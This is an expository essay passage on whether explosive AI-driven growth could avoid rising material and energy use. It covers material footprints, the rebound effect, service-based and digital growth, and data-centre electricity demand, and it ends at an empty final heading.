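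Limits matter because a country can cut its footprint and still use far more than its share. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington assume a world limit of 50 billion tonnes a year, which is 6.3 tonnes per person if divided equally, and also try limits of 25 and 100 billion. Britain, Germany, Austria, Belgium and Spain exceed even the loosest limit, 12.6 tonnes per person. After all these checks, the evidence still shows a real but recent fall in a few countries. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington give Cuba as their example of a fall that fits within their limits, but they class it as temporary.

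### What green-growth economists can reply

The long British series is weaker evidence than it looks. Britain's material use grew over most of those 149 years, so a curve fitted to all of them mostly reflects that growth. Only about eight years of data follow the turning point, too few to show whether the fall will last. The standard for "structural" decoupling is also nearly impossible for an industrial country to meet, because the footprint must fall on average over the whole period since industrialisation began. For example, a country whose footprint rose from 5 tonnes per person to 20 and then fell to 8 would not meet it.

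The footprint also has faults. It is calculated from spending, so it assumes that every dollar spent on an industry's products represents the same tonnage, even if one customer buys cheap cement and another buys fine ceramics. The UN also revises its estimates. The latest version cut Britain's 1970 footprint by 2.88 tonnes per person, which makes the later rise steeper and the curve more hump-shaped. Requena-i-Mora and Brockington acknowledge that such revisions partly explain why they found as many as 25 candidates.

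Some rich countries have also had flat material footprints for decades, with no housing crash to explain them. According to the International Resource Panel's *Understanding Natural Resource Use with the IRP Global Material Flows Database*, France's footprint stayed between roughly 900 million and 1.2 billion tonnes from 1970 to 2024. Its economy more than doubled over the same period. This is better evidence for green growth than the American metals data, because it includes the materials used to produce imports.

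Another reply is that tonnes are a poor measure of harm. Breakthrough Institute's *How Much Does Material Consumption Matter for the Environment?* notes that materials differ widely in how they affect land, water and the climate. Nearly half of the world's material use by weight is sand, gravel and similar minerals, so a country that stops building motorways can cut its material footprint sharply with little effect on the climate. Wernick also asks whether total mass can capture environmental impact.

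This is a good objection to using footprints as a measure of environmental damage, but it does not support the case for explosive growth without more throughput. Workers or robots must still dig the gravel, move it and use a lot of heat to turn limestone into cement.

A bigger problem is that rich countries have decoupled from material use only during periods of low growth, according to a 2024 study by Alonso-Fernández and Regueiro-Ferreira that Requena-i-Mora and Brockington cite. Slow-growing countries build little, and construction accounts for much of the weight of materials used. France and Britain therefore show that an economy can grow by about 2% a year on a flat supply of materials, but not that it can grow rapidly on one.

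### Why better technology has not been enough

If firms constantly find ways to use less, total use could still rise because people buy more. Magee and Devezas (2016), in *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory*, worked out when savings win. Suppose technology improves at a rate k, so that the material needed for a given function, such as storing a bit of data, falls at that rate. The function also gets cheaper, and people buy more of it, which is a rebound effect. If ε is the percentage rise in demand when the price falls by 1%, this adds ε × k to material use. Rising income per person, at a rate g, adds another ε × g, since Magee and Devezas assume that demand responds equally to price and income. Population growth adds n. Total use of the material falls only if

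n + ε × (k + g) < k

If the elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5, population grows 1% a year and income grows 3%, the rate of technical progress (k) must exceed 5% a year for total material use to fall. If ε is 1 or more, no rate of progress is enough, because each saving in material leads to at least as much extra demand.

Computer memory shows why. Between 1972 and 2007, the price of a bit of memory fell by about 36% a year, and Magee and Devezas assume that the material per bit fell as fast. Demand for bits grew by about 83% a year, so on that assumption material use rose by around 17% a year (1.83 × 0.64 ≈ 1.17). Dividing the growth in demand by the sum of income growth and the rate of price decline, all as continuous rates, gives an ε of 1.28.

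If engineers had improved memory twice as fast, material per bit would have fallen by 59% a year instead of 36%. But at the same ε, demand would have more than tripled every year, so material use would have risen by about 33% a year instead of 18%. Faster progress would have reduced material use only if buyers had responded less strongly to falling prices.

Magee and Devezas applied their test to 57 past cases: 40 chemicals and metals, 13 energy technologies and four kinds of computer hardware or electronics. None met the condition. They use falling prices as a proxy for falling material use, although a price can also fall because labour or energy gets cheaper. They also add 2% a year for population growth to demand figures that seem to cover whole industries and so already include it. Without that addition, estimated material use is flat for hard disks and transistors and still rises in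 the other 55 cases.

The chemical data end by 1972, so they also checked world use of 69 materials between 1960 and 2010. Only six declined. Governments had restricted four of them, asbestos, beryllium, mercury and thallium, because they are toxic. Substitutes probably replaced wool and tellurium, and use of synthetic fibres grew by more than use of wool fell. The contrast with McAfee's list of American metals suggests that much of the US decline reflects a shift in where people make and use things.

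The model leaves out substitution between materials and assumes that ε stays constant, even though people eventually have enough of some goods. Magee and Devezas think the main remaining hope is a radical change of technology, such as video calls replacing long-distance travel. In their less encouraging example of silicon, the number of transistors sold each year rose about a billionfold between 1968 and 2005, while the silicon in each one shrank almost as much. Silicon use still grew by 345% after 1970, against 472% for GDP, partly because industry found other uses for it, including solar panels.

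### What explosive growth would require

By the same condition, keeping total material use flat becomes much harder at 30% growth. The table gives the annual fall in material per unit of function that this would require, assuming a constant population.

| Percentage rise in demand for a 1% rise in income or fall in price (ε) | Required fall at 3% growth | Required fall at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
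| 0.3 | 1.3% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 65% |
| 1 or more | impossible | impossible |

Hard disks improved fastest in the sample, at about 48% a year. Steel, cement and timber have never improved nearly that fast, and AI would have to speed up progress in these old industries enormously. An economy could make this easier by shifting towards goods that people already have nearly enough of, but its growth would then have to come from something else.

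Material use has grown more slowly than income, so past growth implies a smaller rise in extraction than a constant ratio of tonnes to dollars would. Between 1970 and 2024, world material use per person rose by 57% while income per person rose by 137%. This implies an elasticity of about 0.52, close to the 0.51 that Requena-i-Mora and Brockington found across countries. If that elasticity held for ten years of 30% growth with a constant population, extraction would roughly quadruple, to more than 400 billion tonnes a year. UNEP warns that extraction could rise by 60% between 2020 and 2060 without urgent action. At 30% growth and the same elasticity, it would rise that much in about three and a half years.

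The increase in extraction could be much larger if machines mostly built more machines. Between 2000 and 2012, when much of the world's growth came from construction and heavy industry, extraction grew faster than output. If that happened again while the economy grew 30% a year, extraction would rise by at least 30% a year.

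## Do efficiency gains reduce energy use?

British industry ran on coal in the 1860s, and people who feared that the mines would run out hoped that more efficient use would make the coal last. The English economist William Stanley Jevons called this hope "wholly a confusion of ideas" in *The Coal Question* (1865). He expected more efficient use to increase the total amount of coal burned. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and their total consumption had then grown tenfold, which implies that their iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

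Jevons explained this by treating an industry's coal use as the number of furnaces times the coal each one burns. A furnace that needs less coal earns more profit, so investors build more furnaces. The price of iron then falls, and people find new uses for it. Cheaper iron also helps other industries that burn coal. He made an exception for household fires, which used about a third of the country's coal. He thought most of the coal families saved at home would stay saved.

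The Scottish figures show that coal use rose after efficiency improved, but not how much of the rise was due to the improvement. Railways would have increased the demand for iron anyway. To measure the effect, economists have to estimate how much energy people would have used without the improvement.

### Measuring rebound

The rebound effect is the share of an expected energy saving that disappears because greater efficiency leads to more use:

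R = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

Direct rebound happens when someone buys a car that uses less petrol per kilometre and then drives further. If they spend the savings on a flight, which also burns fuel, that is indirect rebound. Macroeconomic effects occur when many drivers buy less petrol, which lowers its price so that other people buy more, and when cheaper transport helps the economy grow. Economy-wide rebound is the total of all these responses.

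Let η be the percentage change in energy use when efficiency rises by 1%. If nobody changes their behaviour, energy use falls by 1% and η is −1. For small changes, then,

R = 1 + η

*Optimal Consumption and Investment with Energy-Efficiency Adoption* (2026) gives the classical definition of rebound as the percentage rise in the use of energy services, such as heating or kilometres driven, when efficiency rises by 1%.

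Suppose an economy uses 100 units of energy a year and all its equipment becomes 10% more efficient. The same services now need 100/1.1, or 90.9 units, so the expected saving is 9.1 units. With no rebound, energy use falls to 90.9. With 50% rebound, half the expected saving is lost, so energy use falls only to 95.5 and people get 5% more heat, light and motion. With 100% rebound, it stays at 100 and they get 10% more. Jevons claimed that rebound exceeds 100%, which economists call backfire. At 120%, energy use would rise to 101.8.

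### Household studies

The best data on direct rebound come from households. Most researchers infer it from fuel prices, assuming that drivers respond the same way to a cheaper kilometre whether the petrol price fell or the engine improved. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, selected the studies of rich countries that they considered most reliable. Most of these implied a direct rebound of 5% to 25% for driving and household electricity, though a German study of driving gave 46%. Spending the savings on other goods typically adds 5 to 15 percentage points. The paper's estimate of the total is 20% to 40%.

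Drivers may respond differently to better fuel efficiency than to cheaper petrol, since they see the petrol price every time they fill up. Some studies found that they respond less to efficiency, and others found that they respond as much or more. New products also differ from old ones in ways other than efficiency. In one American field experiment, households that received efficient washing machines did slightly more washing, partly because the new machines were larger. In Mexico, a government scheme helped people replace old appliances. The new refrigerators cut electricity use by only 7%, and the new air conditioners increased it.

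The main limitation is that these studies cover only the people who use the improved product, usually over a short period. They leave out factories, where Jevons expected the strongest response, and any effect on economic growth.

### Simulations of whole economies

To include those responses, many researchers use computable general equilibrium models, which are sets of equations for what industries and households buy and sell, fitted to a country's accounts. Researchers run the model with and without a gain in energy productivity of, say, 5%, and compare energy use. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 21 such studies in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*. The average rebound was 58%, and in 13 studies it was about 50% or more.

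Rebound estimates for single countries depend heavily on trade. Two studies with similar methods estimated a rebound of about 30% for the UK and more than 130% for Scotland. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to the rest of Britain, so when its power becomes cheaper, it generates more for export. Some of that output replaces power that England would have generated, but a model of Scotland alone does not count the English saving. Three of the studies modelled the whole world, the relevant scale for explosive growth, and estimated rebounds between 47% and 90%.

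The results also depend on how easily firms can replace other inputs with energy, a figure that modellers mostly assume. The CES production function used earlier for a fixed energy supply shows why. If the price of energy and the stock of other inputs stay the same, and energy has a share s of income, then for small improvements

R = σ / (1 − s)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When energy has 5% of income, the three estimates of σ from Koetse and colleagues, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.83, give rebounds of 27%, 54% and 87%. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, where σ is 1, rebound is 105% and Jevons is right. An economy in which machines can easily replace energy can therefore grow a long way on a fixed energy supply, but in the same economy efficiency gains save little energy when the supply is free to expand.

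Brockway and colleagues also reviewed 12 studies that used other methods, which gave an average rebound of 71%. The estimates varied widely. One study's results for individual countries ranged from −2,716% in Brazil to 636% in Indonesia, which the reviewers considered implausible. An earlier paper led by Brockway analysed US data for 1980 to 2010 in two ways, which gave 13% and 40%. The reviewers still concluded that rebound probably erodes more than half of expected savings, because such different methods so often gave large estimates.

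Most published energy scenarios leave out much of this effect. In nine of the 15 scenarios for which the reviewers had figures, energy use per unit of GDP falls by more than 2.4% a year during the 2020s, twice the average rate since 1971. The IEA assumed an economy-wide rebound of only 10% in its 2012 outlook and did not mention the assumption in later editions.

### The American time series

Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019) tried to measure rebound with as few assumptions as possible in *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions*. They used US data on energy use, GDP and energy prices, monthly from 1992 and quarterly from 1973, both up to 2016. With a statistical model, they predicted each period's figures from earlier ones, then split the prediction errors into three independent sources, one for each variable. They treated a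 surprise fall in energy use that neither GDP nor prices explained as an efficiency gain, and traced how energy use changed afterwards.

Most of the saving disappeared within a year. In the monthly data, rebound was 76% to 90% after one year, depending on the statistical technique, and about 100% after four. In the quarterly data, which start in 1973, it was 108% to 117% after four years, though most of the margins of error included 100%. Later researchers using related methods got similar results. Berner and colleagues estimated 78% to 101% for the United States and four European countries. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, let the relationships between the variables change over time and also found rebound close to 100%, with savings that lasted no more than three years.

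These results share a weakness because the researchers never observe efficiency itself. A mild winter, like an efficiency gain, cuts energy use in a way that GDP and prices may not explain. When the weather returns to normal, the saving disappears, which would look like complete rebound in the data. The method can also underestimate rebound because it misses the part that happens immediately. American carmakers, for example, used much of the improvement in their engines to make cars heavier and more powerful. Over a few decades, power rose by 80% and fuel economy by only 6.5%.

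Bruns and colleagues attribute the long fall in US energy use per dollar of GDP mainly to sources of growth other than energy efficiency, which would make it consistent with full rebound. When GDP rose for reasons unrelated to energy, energy use rose much less than GDP did, partly because the extra demand pushed up energy prices.

### The case for small rebound

Before these time-series estimates appeared, Gillingham and colleagues criticised earlier attempts to infer rebound from historical data. They thought it may be impossible to separate the causes, because energy use, efficiency and income have all risen for a century. They considered simulations useful for understanding the mechanisms but did not trust the numerical results. They instead estimated each part of rebound from economic theory and the best available elasticities.

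For the effect of lower fuel prices, they start from supply and demand. If American cars become more efficient, the world oil price falls and people elsewhere buy more. The share of the saving that this cancels is roughly

demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

with both taken as positive numbers. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, the share is about 29%. It can never reach 100%, because the price falls only if people are buying less oil in total. Backfire would therefore have to come from growth, and they expected that effect to be small because energy mostly complements other inputs and does not replace them. Adding 30% for households' own responses, 25% for prices and 5% for growth, they doubted that total rebound would usually exceed 60%.

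This estimate is close to the average of the simulations, so the main disagreement is with the time-series studies. Gillingham and colleagues count only mechanisms that they can estimate credibly, and admit that they know little about how efficiency affects innovation. The time-series researchers count every change that follows a surprise fall in energy use, including changes that efficiency may not have caused.

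Comparisons between countries suggest that the rebound is towards the higher end of the estimates. The economist Arthur van Benthem found that developing countries use about as much energy at a given income as today's rich countries once did, even though they can buy far more efficient products. Csereklyei and colleagues similarly found that the relationship between energy use and income hardly changed in forty years. But neither result shows that efficiency caused the extra use, since tastes and industries also changed. For gains that save only energy, the rebound is probably well above half, but it is unclear whether it is nearer 60% or 100%. The evidence for general backfire is weak.

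### If AI speeds up efficiency research

Every simulation in the review by Brockway and colleagues covers gains that make only energy more productive. Bruns and colleagues likewise measure only energy efficiency improvements that are unrelated to labour-saving ones. Real inventions often save both energy and labour. James Watt's steam engine used less coal than earlier engines and did work that had needed horses and people. Brockway and colleagues expect rebound to be larger in such cases, because output grows more.

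The CES function gives an idea of how much larger. The table assumes that energy's share of income starts at 5%, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and the price of energy and the numbers of machines and workers do not change.

| What becomes 10% more productive | Output | Energy use | Energy use per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy only | +0.2% | −4.4% | −4.7% |
| Everything except energy | +10% | +10% | no change |
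| Energy and everything else | +10.3% | +5.1% | −4.7% |

Energy use per unit of output falls by 4.7% in both the first and last rows, so a company that looked only at that figure could not tell the two cases apart. But total energy use falls when only energy becomes more productive and rises when everything does. Relative to the expected saving of 9.1%, rebound is about 51% in the first case and 157% in the second.

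AI research would probably produce far more gains of the second and third kinds. If energy makes up 5% of costs, a 10% saving on energy cuts total costs by 0.5%, while a 10% saving on everything else cuts them by 9.5%. Investors would therefore have most AI researchers work on saving labour and machines, at least until energy became expensive. Cheap discoveries also cause more rebound than costly rules. A more efficient boiler that costs nothing extra leaves people with more money to spend on other things, while a rule that forces them to buy an expensive one leaves them with less.

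Suppose that progress in saving labour and capital would by itself make both output and energy use grow by 30% a year, and that AI also makes energy use 20% more efficient every year. For comparison, world energy use per unit of GDP fell by 1.8% in 2025.

| Economy-wide rebound | Annual growth in energy use | Energy use after ten years (now = 1) | Annual efficiency gain that would keep energy use flat |
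|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 2.2 | 30% |
| 50% | 19% | 5.5 | 69% |
| 100% | 30% | 13.8 | none is enough |

At 100% rebound, faster research does not reduce energy use in the long run. Magee and Devezas reached the same conclusion for materials when demand rises at least as fast as the price falls. Efficiency gains would still save some energy until rebound is complete. In one of the monthly US estimates, 22% of the saving remained after one year and 6% after two. If new gains of 20% arrived every year and rebounded at that pace, energy use would stay about a fifth lower than without them, but growth of 30% a year would cancel that reduction in less than a year.

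Full rebound therefore rules out absolute decoupling through efficiency alone, but not relative decoupling. In the example of the economy that uses 100 units of energy, 100% rebound left energy use unchanged but gave people 10% more heat, light and motion. This adds to output, so output per unit of energy rises. Population growth and labour-saving progress keep adding to energy use, and under full rebound efficiency does nothing to offset them. For much of the period since 1971, world energy use has risen, but more slowly than GDP, which is what one would expect if rebound were large.

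### What could limit rebound

People eventually have enough of some services. A family with a warm house does not heat it to 30°C just because its boiler has improved. American drivers responded much less to petrol prices between 2001 and 2006 (elasticity at most 0.08) than in the late 1970s (at least 0.21). However, in an economy of automated factories building more factories, most buyers would be firms, which want more energy as long as they can sell their output or use it to expand. AI computing has shown little sign of saturation so far, since its total electricity use has risen while energy per operation has fallen.

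Higher energy prices can cancel rebound. If efficiency and the price of energy both rise by 10%, heating a room costs the same as before, so people have no added reason to use more heat. Prices can rise on their own if supply is slow to expand, and they can recover after a fall because energy companies that earn less invest less in new supply. To keep energy use flat at 30% growth in the CES example, efficiency and the price of energy would both have to rise by 30% a year, making energy about 14 times as expensive after ten years. Investors would then have a strong incentive to build more power stations, and if they succeeded, the price would stop rising and rebound would return.

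A government could offset the rebound by taxing energy. In a model of Austria by Kulmer and Seebauer, which Santetti describes, households became 10% more efficient in their use of fossil fuels, the rebound was 65%, and a 43% tax on fossil fuels cancelled it. The tax had to be much larger than the efficiency gain because most of the rebound came from households spending their savings on other things. Brockway and Sorrell (2021) suggest carbon taxes and higher efficiency targets to make up for rebound. A carbon tax would limit emissions from explosive growth, but firms could avoid it by switching to solar or nuclear power, and the tax would then give them no reason to use less energy.

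A cap on total energy use would be more certain to work, because if one firm used more, another would have to use less. It would need to cover the whole world, or energy-intensive industries would move to countries outside it. Gillingham and colleagues object to policies aimed at rebound itself, since people benefit from driving further or heating another room. They count rebound as a benefit of an efficiency policy unless the extra energy use severely harms others, for example through pollution. Their objection is stronger at 3% growth than at 30%, when energy use could exceed what the available land and materials can supply. But a cap would also limit output, as the fixed energy supply considered earlier did.

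## Could growth come mostly from digital goods and services?

Efficiency gains reduce the energy needed for things people already buy, but output can also grow because people buy different things. A film, a legal opinion, a computer program or a better drug can add a lot to GDP even though it weighs almost nothing. Once a company has written a program, it can supply another million copies with very little extra energy. If nearly all the new output of an explosively growing economy were like this, its energy and material use could stay roughly flat.

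### Growth through better products

In *A Theory of Endogenous Degrowth and Environmental Sustainability*, Aghion, Boppart and colleagues (2025) distinguish innovation that lets workers make more goods from innovation that makes goods better. They point out that an iPhone 16 has about the same environmental footprint as an iPhone 3, and a gourmet restaurant about the same as a fast-food outlet. People pay more for the better version, so output grows without using more material.

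In their model, researchers shift from quantity towards quality for two reasons. As factories become more productive, materials account for less of the cost of finished products, so there is less to gain from improving factories further. People also spend a larger share of their income on luxuries as they get richer, and services make up 93% of the cost of luxuries in the model, compared with 41% for necessities. Material production eventually levels off, but improvements in quality can keep raising living standards.

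US data fit the theory reasonably well. Industries that devote 10 percentage points more of their costs to services emit about 19.5% less CO2 per dollar of sales. Households earning $80,000 to $100,000 spent about 67% of their budget on services in 2002 and 75% in 2017.

However, the theory predicts slow growth. Aghion and colleagues estimate that research is about three times as effective at raising material productivity as at raising quality, so growth slows as researchers switch to quality. They expect output per person to grow about 1.5% a year for the rest of this century, a twentieth of the explosive rate. In their model, emissions fall mainly because material productivity grows more slowly. If the direction of research stays as it was in 1900, emissions in the model soar. AI that made factories much more productive could therefore keep the economy in their model from becoming weightless.

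### How statisticians count quality

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. Suppose this year's laptop costs $1,000, the same as last year's, but does twice as much work. Statisticians can treat its price as having halved, so each sale counts as two of last year's laptops. They do this by comparing the prices of old and new models while both are on sale, or by relating price to performance. Measured output can then double without using any more metal or plastic.

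It is hard to judge whether a lesson or a medical consultation has improved. Aghion and colleagues use the prices of luxuries and necessities to estimate how much quality improvement official statistics miss. Between 2002 and 2017, official prices rose about 1 percentage point a year faster for luxuries than for necessities. The model reproduces this gap if official figures capture 67% of quality gains. If they captured none, measured US growth between 2000 and 2019 would have averaged 0.7% a year, even with the same goods and services.

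For explosive growth to come from quality alone, with total spending unchanged, the average product would have to become 30% better every year, which is equivalent to the price index falling by 23% a year. Computer memory has improved faster than that, but haircuts, houses and meals have not.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the value people get from digital goods could keep growing exponentially for long. In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he imagines virtual worlds that become 4% more enjoyable every year, and so a billion times more enjoyable after 529 years. A user would then be indifferent between keeping today's version and taking a gamble with a one-in-two-billion chance of getting the future version and a near-certainty of getting one half as enjoyable as today's. Hanson thinks humans are nothing like that. At 30% a year, the billionfold gain would take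 only 79 years. His argument is stronger against growth over generations than over the first decade, when people could still gain a lot from better medicine or entertainment.

### Could energy become almost free?

The physicist Thomas Murphy accepts that art dealing, counselling and gambling can move a lot of money with little energy, but denies that such activities could become nearly the whole economy. In *Limits to economic growth*, he supposes that energy and material use stop growing when half of the economy still depends on them. If total output keeps growing tenfold every century, the physical share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. At 30% annual growth, it would reach those levels in about 9 and 18 years.

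Murphy finds this absurd, because food and energy would become almost free even though everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. One person could buy the entire supply and then raise the price. He concludes that the share of income spent on physical resources must eventually stop falling, and that growth will then end. If weightless activities could reach only 75% of the economy, output could only double after physical growth stopped. At 30% growth a year, that doubling would take less than three years.

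In the Do the Math post *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy recounts a dinner with an unnamed economist who agrees that energy's share of the economy might not fall below 1%. Murphy then says that the other 99% cannot keep growing, because energy prices would rise along with GDP and cause only inflation.

This step is wrong. Real growth is the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by what they spend on each item:

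g = s₁ × g₁ + s₂ × g₂ + …

Here s is an item's share of spending and g is the growth in its quantity. If energy keeps a 1% share and its quantity stays flat while everything else grows by 30%, the economy grows by 0.99 × 30%, or 29.7%. Energy becomes much more expensive relative to other goods, but people do have more of those goods. Hanson makes the same point with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which energy's share stays fixed while output grows without limit.

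Another economist, Noah Smith, replied on his blog, Noahpinion, to the claim that someone could buy all the energy. He points out that air is finite, essential and free, yet nobody corners the market, because buying it up would raise its price until the buyer had to stop. This answers Murphy's claim about a single buyer, but air is a poor model for energy in a booming economy. Air is free because there is far more of it than anyone wants, whereas firms would compete hard for a fixed supply of energy.

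Murphy's conclusion could still be right for the opposite reason, that energy would become too expensive. If other inputs are poor substitutes for energy, energy's share of income rises as the economy grows, and output approaches a ceiling. Murphy overlooks this in *Can Economic Growth Last?* (Do the Math, 2011) when he argues that if food shrank to 1% of the economy, farmers' wages would sink far below everyone else's. Farmers could leave for better-paid work, so food producers would have to raise wages and prices, unless machines let fewer farmers grow the same amount.

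### What happened when rich countries moved to services

The economist William Baumol described this mechanism in 1967. *Baumol's disease and dematerialization of the economy* (Kander, 2005) applies his model to the environment. Machines keep raising output per worker in industry, but in many services the worker's time is part of the product. A pianist, for example, cannot play a piece twice as fast without ruining it. If wages rise equally in both sectors, services become steadily more expensive relative to goods.

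For example, suppose that a day's work produces either one chair or one piano lesson, and each costs $100. Factories then become ten times as productive, and all wages rise tenfold. A chair still costs $100, but a lesson now costs $1,000. If people still buy one lesson for every chair, lessons rise from 50% to 91% of their spending, although the economy produces the same mix of chairs and lessons as before.

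Kander found that services took a much larger share of Sweden's economy after 1950 at current prices, but that their share did not grow at constant prices, which remove the effect of services becoming more expensive relative to goods. Swedish CO2 emissions fell after 1970 mainly because the country switched to nuclear power and wood-based fuels. Total energy use stayed stable because growth slowed and each sector used less energy per unit of output. In 2010, Henriques and Kander again found less evidence for dematerialisation through services when they used constant prices.

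Constant-price figures are only as accurate as the price indices used to calculate them. If official figures miss a third of quality gains, and miss more of them in services than in manufacturing, Sweden's real output of services grew faster than Kander's data show. Even so, *Can A Service Transition Save the Planet?* (Economics from the Top Down, 2019) finds that countries with larger service sectors use more fossil fuel per person, whether the sector is measured by jobs or by value added. This is compatible with the lower emissions per dollar that Aghion and colleagues report, because rich countries have large service sectors and use less fuel per dollar of output, but produce much more output per person.

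Service workers also spend their wages on cars, flights and houses. When *Shifting economic activity to services has limited potential* counts this spending as an input to the sector that employs them, all sectors have similar environmental impacts. Ordinary footprint accounts assign a car to the household that buys it, so combining the two methods would count the car twice. Still, the result illustrates that a service economy keeps its environmental impact low only if people spend their income on services too. If AI does the work instead, its owners might still spend the income on goods such as cars.

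### If AI makes services cheap

Baumol's problem arises because services need human time. AI that could teach, diagnose and advise would remove the problem, and services could become the fast-growing sector. Food, housing, transport and energy would then grow more slowly and become more expensive relative to everything else.

Suppose people spend 10% of their income on digital goods and services, and the quantity of these doubles every year while the quantity of everything else grows by 2% a year. The effect on total output depends on the elasticity of substitution between digital and physical things.

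| Elasticity of substitution | Output after ten years (now = 1) | Average growth per year | Digital share of spending after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 17.6 | 33% | 76% |

In the first row, people have a thousand times as many digital goods after ten years, but total output is only about 14% higher than if the quantity of digital goods had not grown. Digital goods become so cheap that they make up almost none of people's spending, and the economy grows at the pace of its slow sectors. Growth is explosive only in the last row, where people readily replace a flight with a virtual trip, or a bigger house with a better headset.

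Aghion and colleagues treat goods and services as complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. New digital products might replace physical goods better than past services did. People may also want little more food or floor space as they get richer, which would raise the digital share of spending at any elasticity. But digital goods can make up most of a growing GDP only if they stay valuable as they become abundant.

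### Whether digital technology has reduced energy use

Data centres are the most encouraging precedent. Between 2010 and 2018, their computing tasks rose more than fivefold and their storage capacity 25-fold, while their energy use grew by only 6%, according to a study by Eric Masanet and colleagues cited in Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption?* (2024). Several earlier forecasts of their electricity use had proved far too high.

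The effect on the whole economy is less clear. In *Digitalization and energy consumption* (2020), Lange, Pohl and Santarius explain that digitalization raises energy use through the making and running of digital equipment and through the economic growth it encourages. It also saves energy by making other activities more efficient and shifting the economy towards services. They conclude that the increases outweigh the savings, partly because digital services use a fair amount of energy themselves and mostly add to existing production instead of replacing it.

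*Digitalization and the Decoupling Debate* (2020), a broader review by the same researchers, compares regions between 1995 and 2017. The digital sector grew faster than GDP in every region. Final energy use fell by 1% in the EU, but rose by 10% in the United States, 100% in India and 149% in China. The researchers warn that these trends do not show what digitalisation caused, and describe the evidence as weak. Other studies disagree. *Is digitalisation boosting the decarbonisation of industries* lists two that found digital technology saves energy overall and two that found it increases energy use. *Electricity Consumption Increases with Advancing Digital Transformation*, from the German research institute ZEW, found that it increases energy use in firms.

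The digital sector's material use is smaller but concentrated in a few materials. According to one estimate in the 2020 review, the sector accounts for about 0.5% of world use of the materials it relies on, but 80% to 90% for gallium, germanium and indium.

### How much electricity AI uses

AI services are close to weightless products. They deliver advice, software and entertainment electronically, and their energy efficiency has improved faster than that of any earlier energy-using technology. Energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A simple text query uses less electricity than a television uses in the time the answer takes to appear. Answering every conventional internet search in the world with a simple AI text reply would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1% of what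 data centres use.

But people also use AI for more demanding tasks. Generating video, reasoning through a hard problem or running an agent that works on a task by itself can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply. A task that takes a thousand times as much energy cancels three years of tenfold annual efficiency improvements. In its slides *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the IEA attributes AI's projected energy growth to such new uses.

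Data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh that the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* gives for world consumption. Their use grew by 17% that year, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, and AI-focused centres to use three times as much as in 2025.

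Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in some countries. In Ireland, they took 5% of metered electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year*. Irish homes used 28%. US data centres use roughly 4.5% of the country's electricity and could use 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis reported in Marshall (2026), *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, gives 9% to 17%, depending on how many planned sites companies build. The current US share is also uncertain, and the International Data Center Authority puts it at 6%, according to E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*.

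Google is an example of how growth can outpace efficiency gains. Its electricity use rose by more than 140% between 2021 and 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth*, or more than 24% a year on average. In 2025 it rose by 37% to 43.6 TWh, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. That is more than the 40.7 TWh Denmark used.

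Google's data centres use 0.09 units of electricity on cooling and other overheads for every unit that reaches the computers, against an industry average of 0.54, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* by Google's sustainability chief, Brandt (2026). Removing that overhead entirely would save only 8% of the electricity, and Google's 2025 growth would use up that saving in about three months. Further savings have to come from chips and software. Brandt says the company has shown that it can decouple growth from its carbon footprint, citing a 2% fall in emissions from its operations. But that fall came from buying clean power, and emissions from Google's suppliers rose by 25%.

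### Whether cheaper AI causes the growth

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford apply Jevons's argument about coal to AI, and warn that efficiency gains do not necessarily reduce its environmental impact. The IEA's figures look like an extreme case. If the energy needed per task fell by 90% in a year and electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, those data centres did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the original kind. Electricity use rose by 50% instead of falling by the expected 90%, so the rebound was about 156% of the expected saving.

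That calculation attributes all of the growth to efficiency, so it has the same weakness as Jevons's figures for Scottish iron. AI also became more capable, and technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, mostly in expectation of future demand. If energy per task had not fallen, some of the new work would still have happened, but much of it would have been too expensive. The figures therefore cannot show that efficiency raised AI's total electricity use, only that a tenfold annual gain was not enough to reduce it.

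The economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath argues in Technosphere's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* that computing must always release heat, because erasing information does, and that this will prevent AI from causing explosive growth. Such a limit exists, but today's chips use many times more energy than the theoretical minimum, so it matters little for the next decade. His point that efficiency leads to more use matters much more for that period.

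### Output per kilowatt-hour

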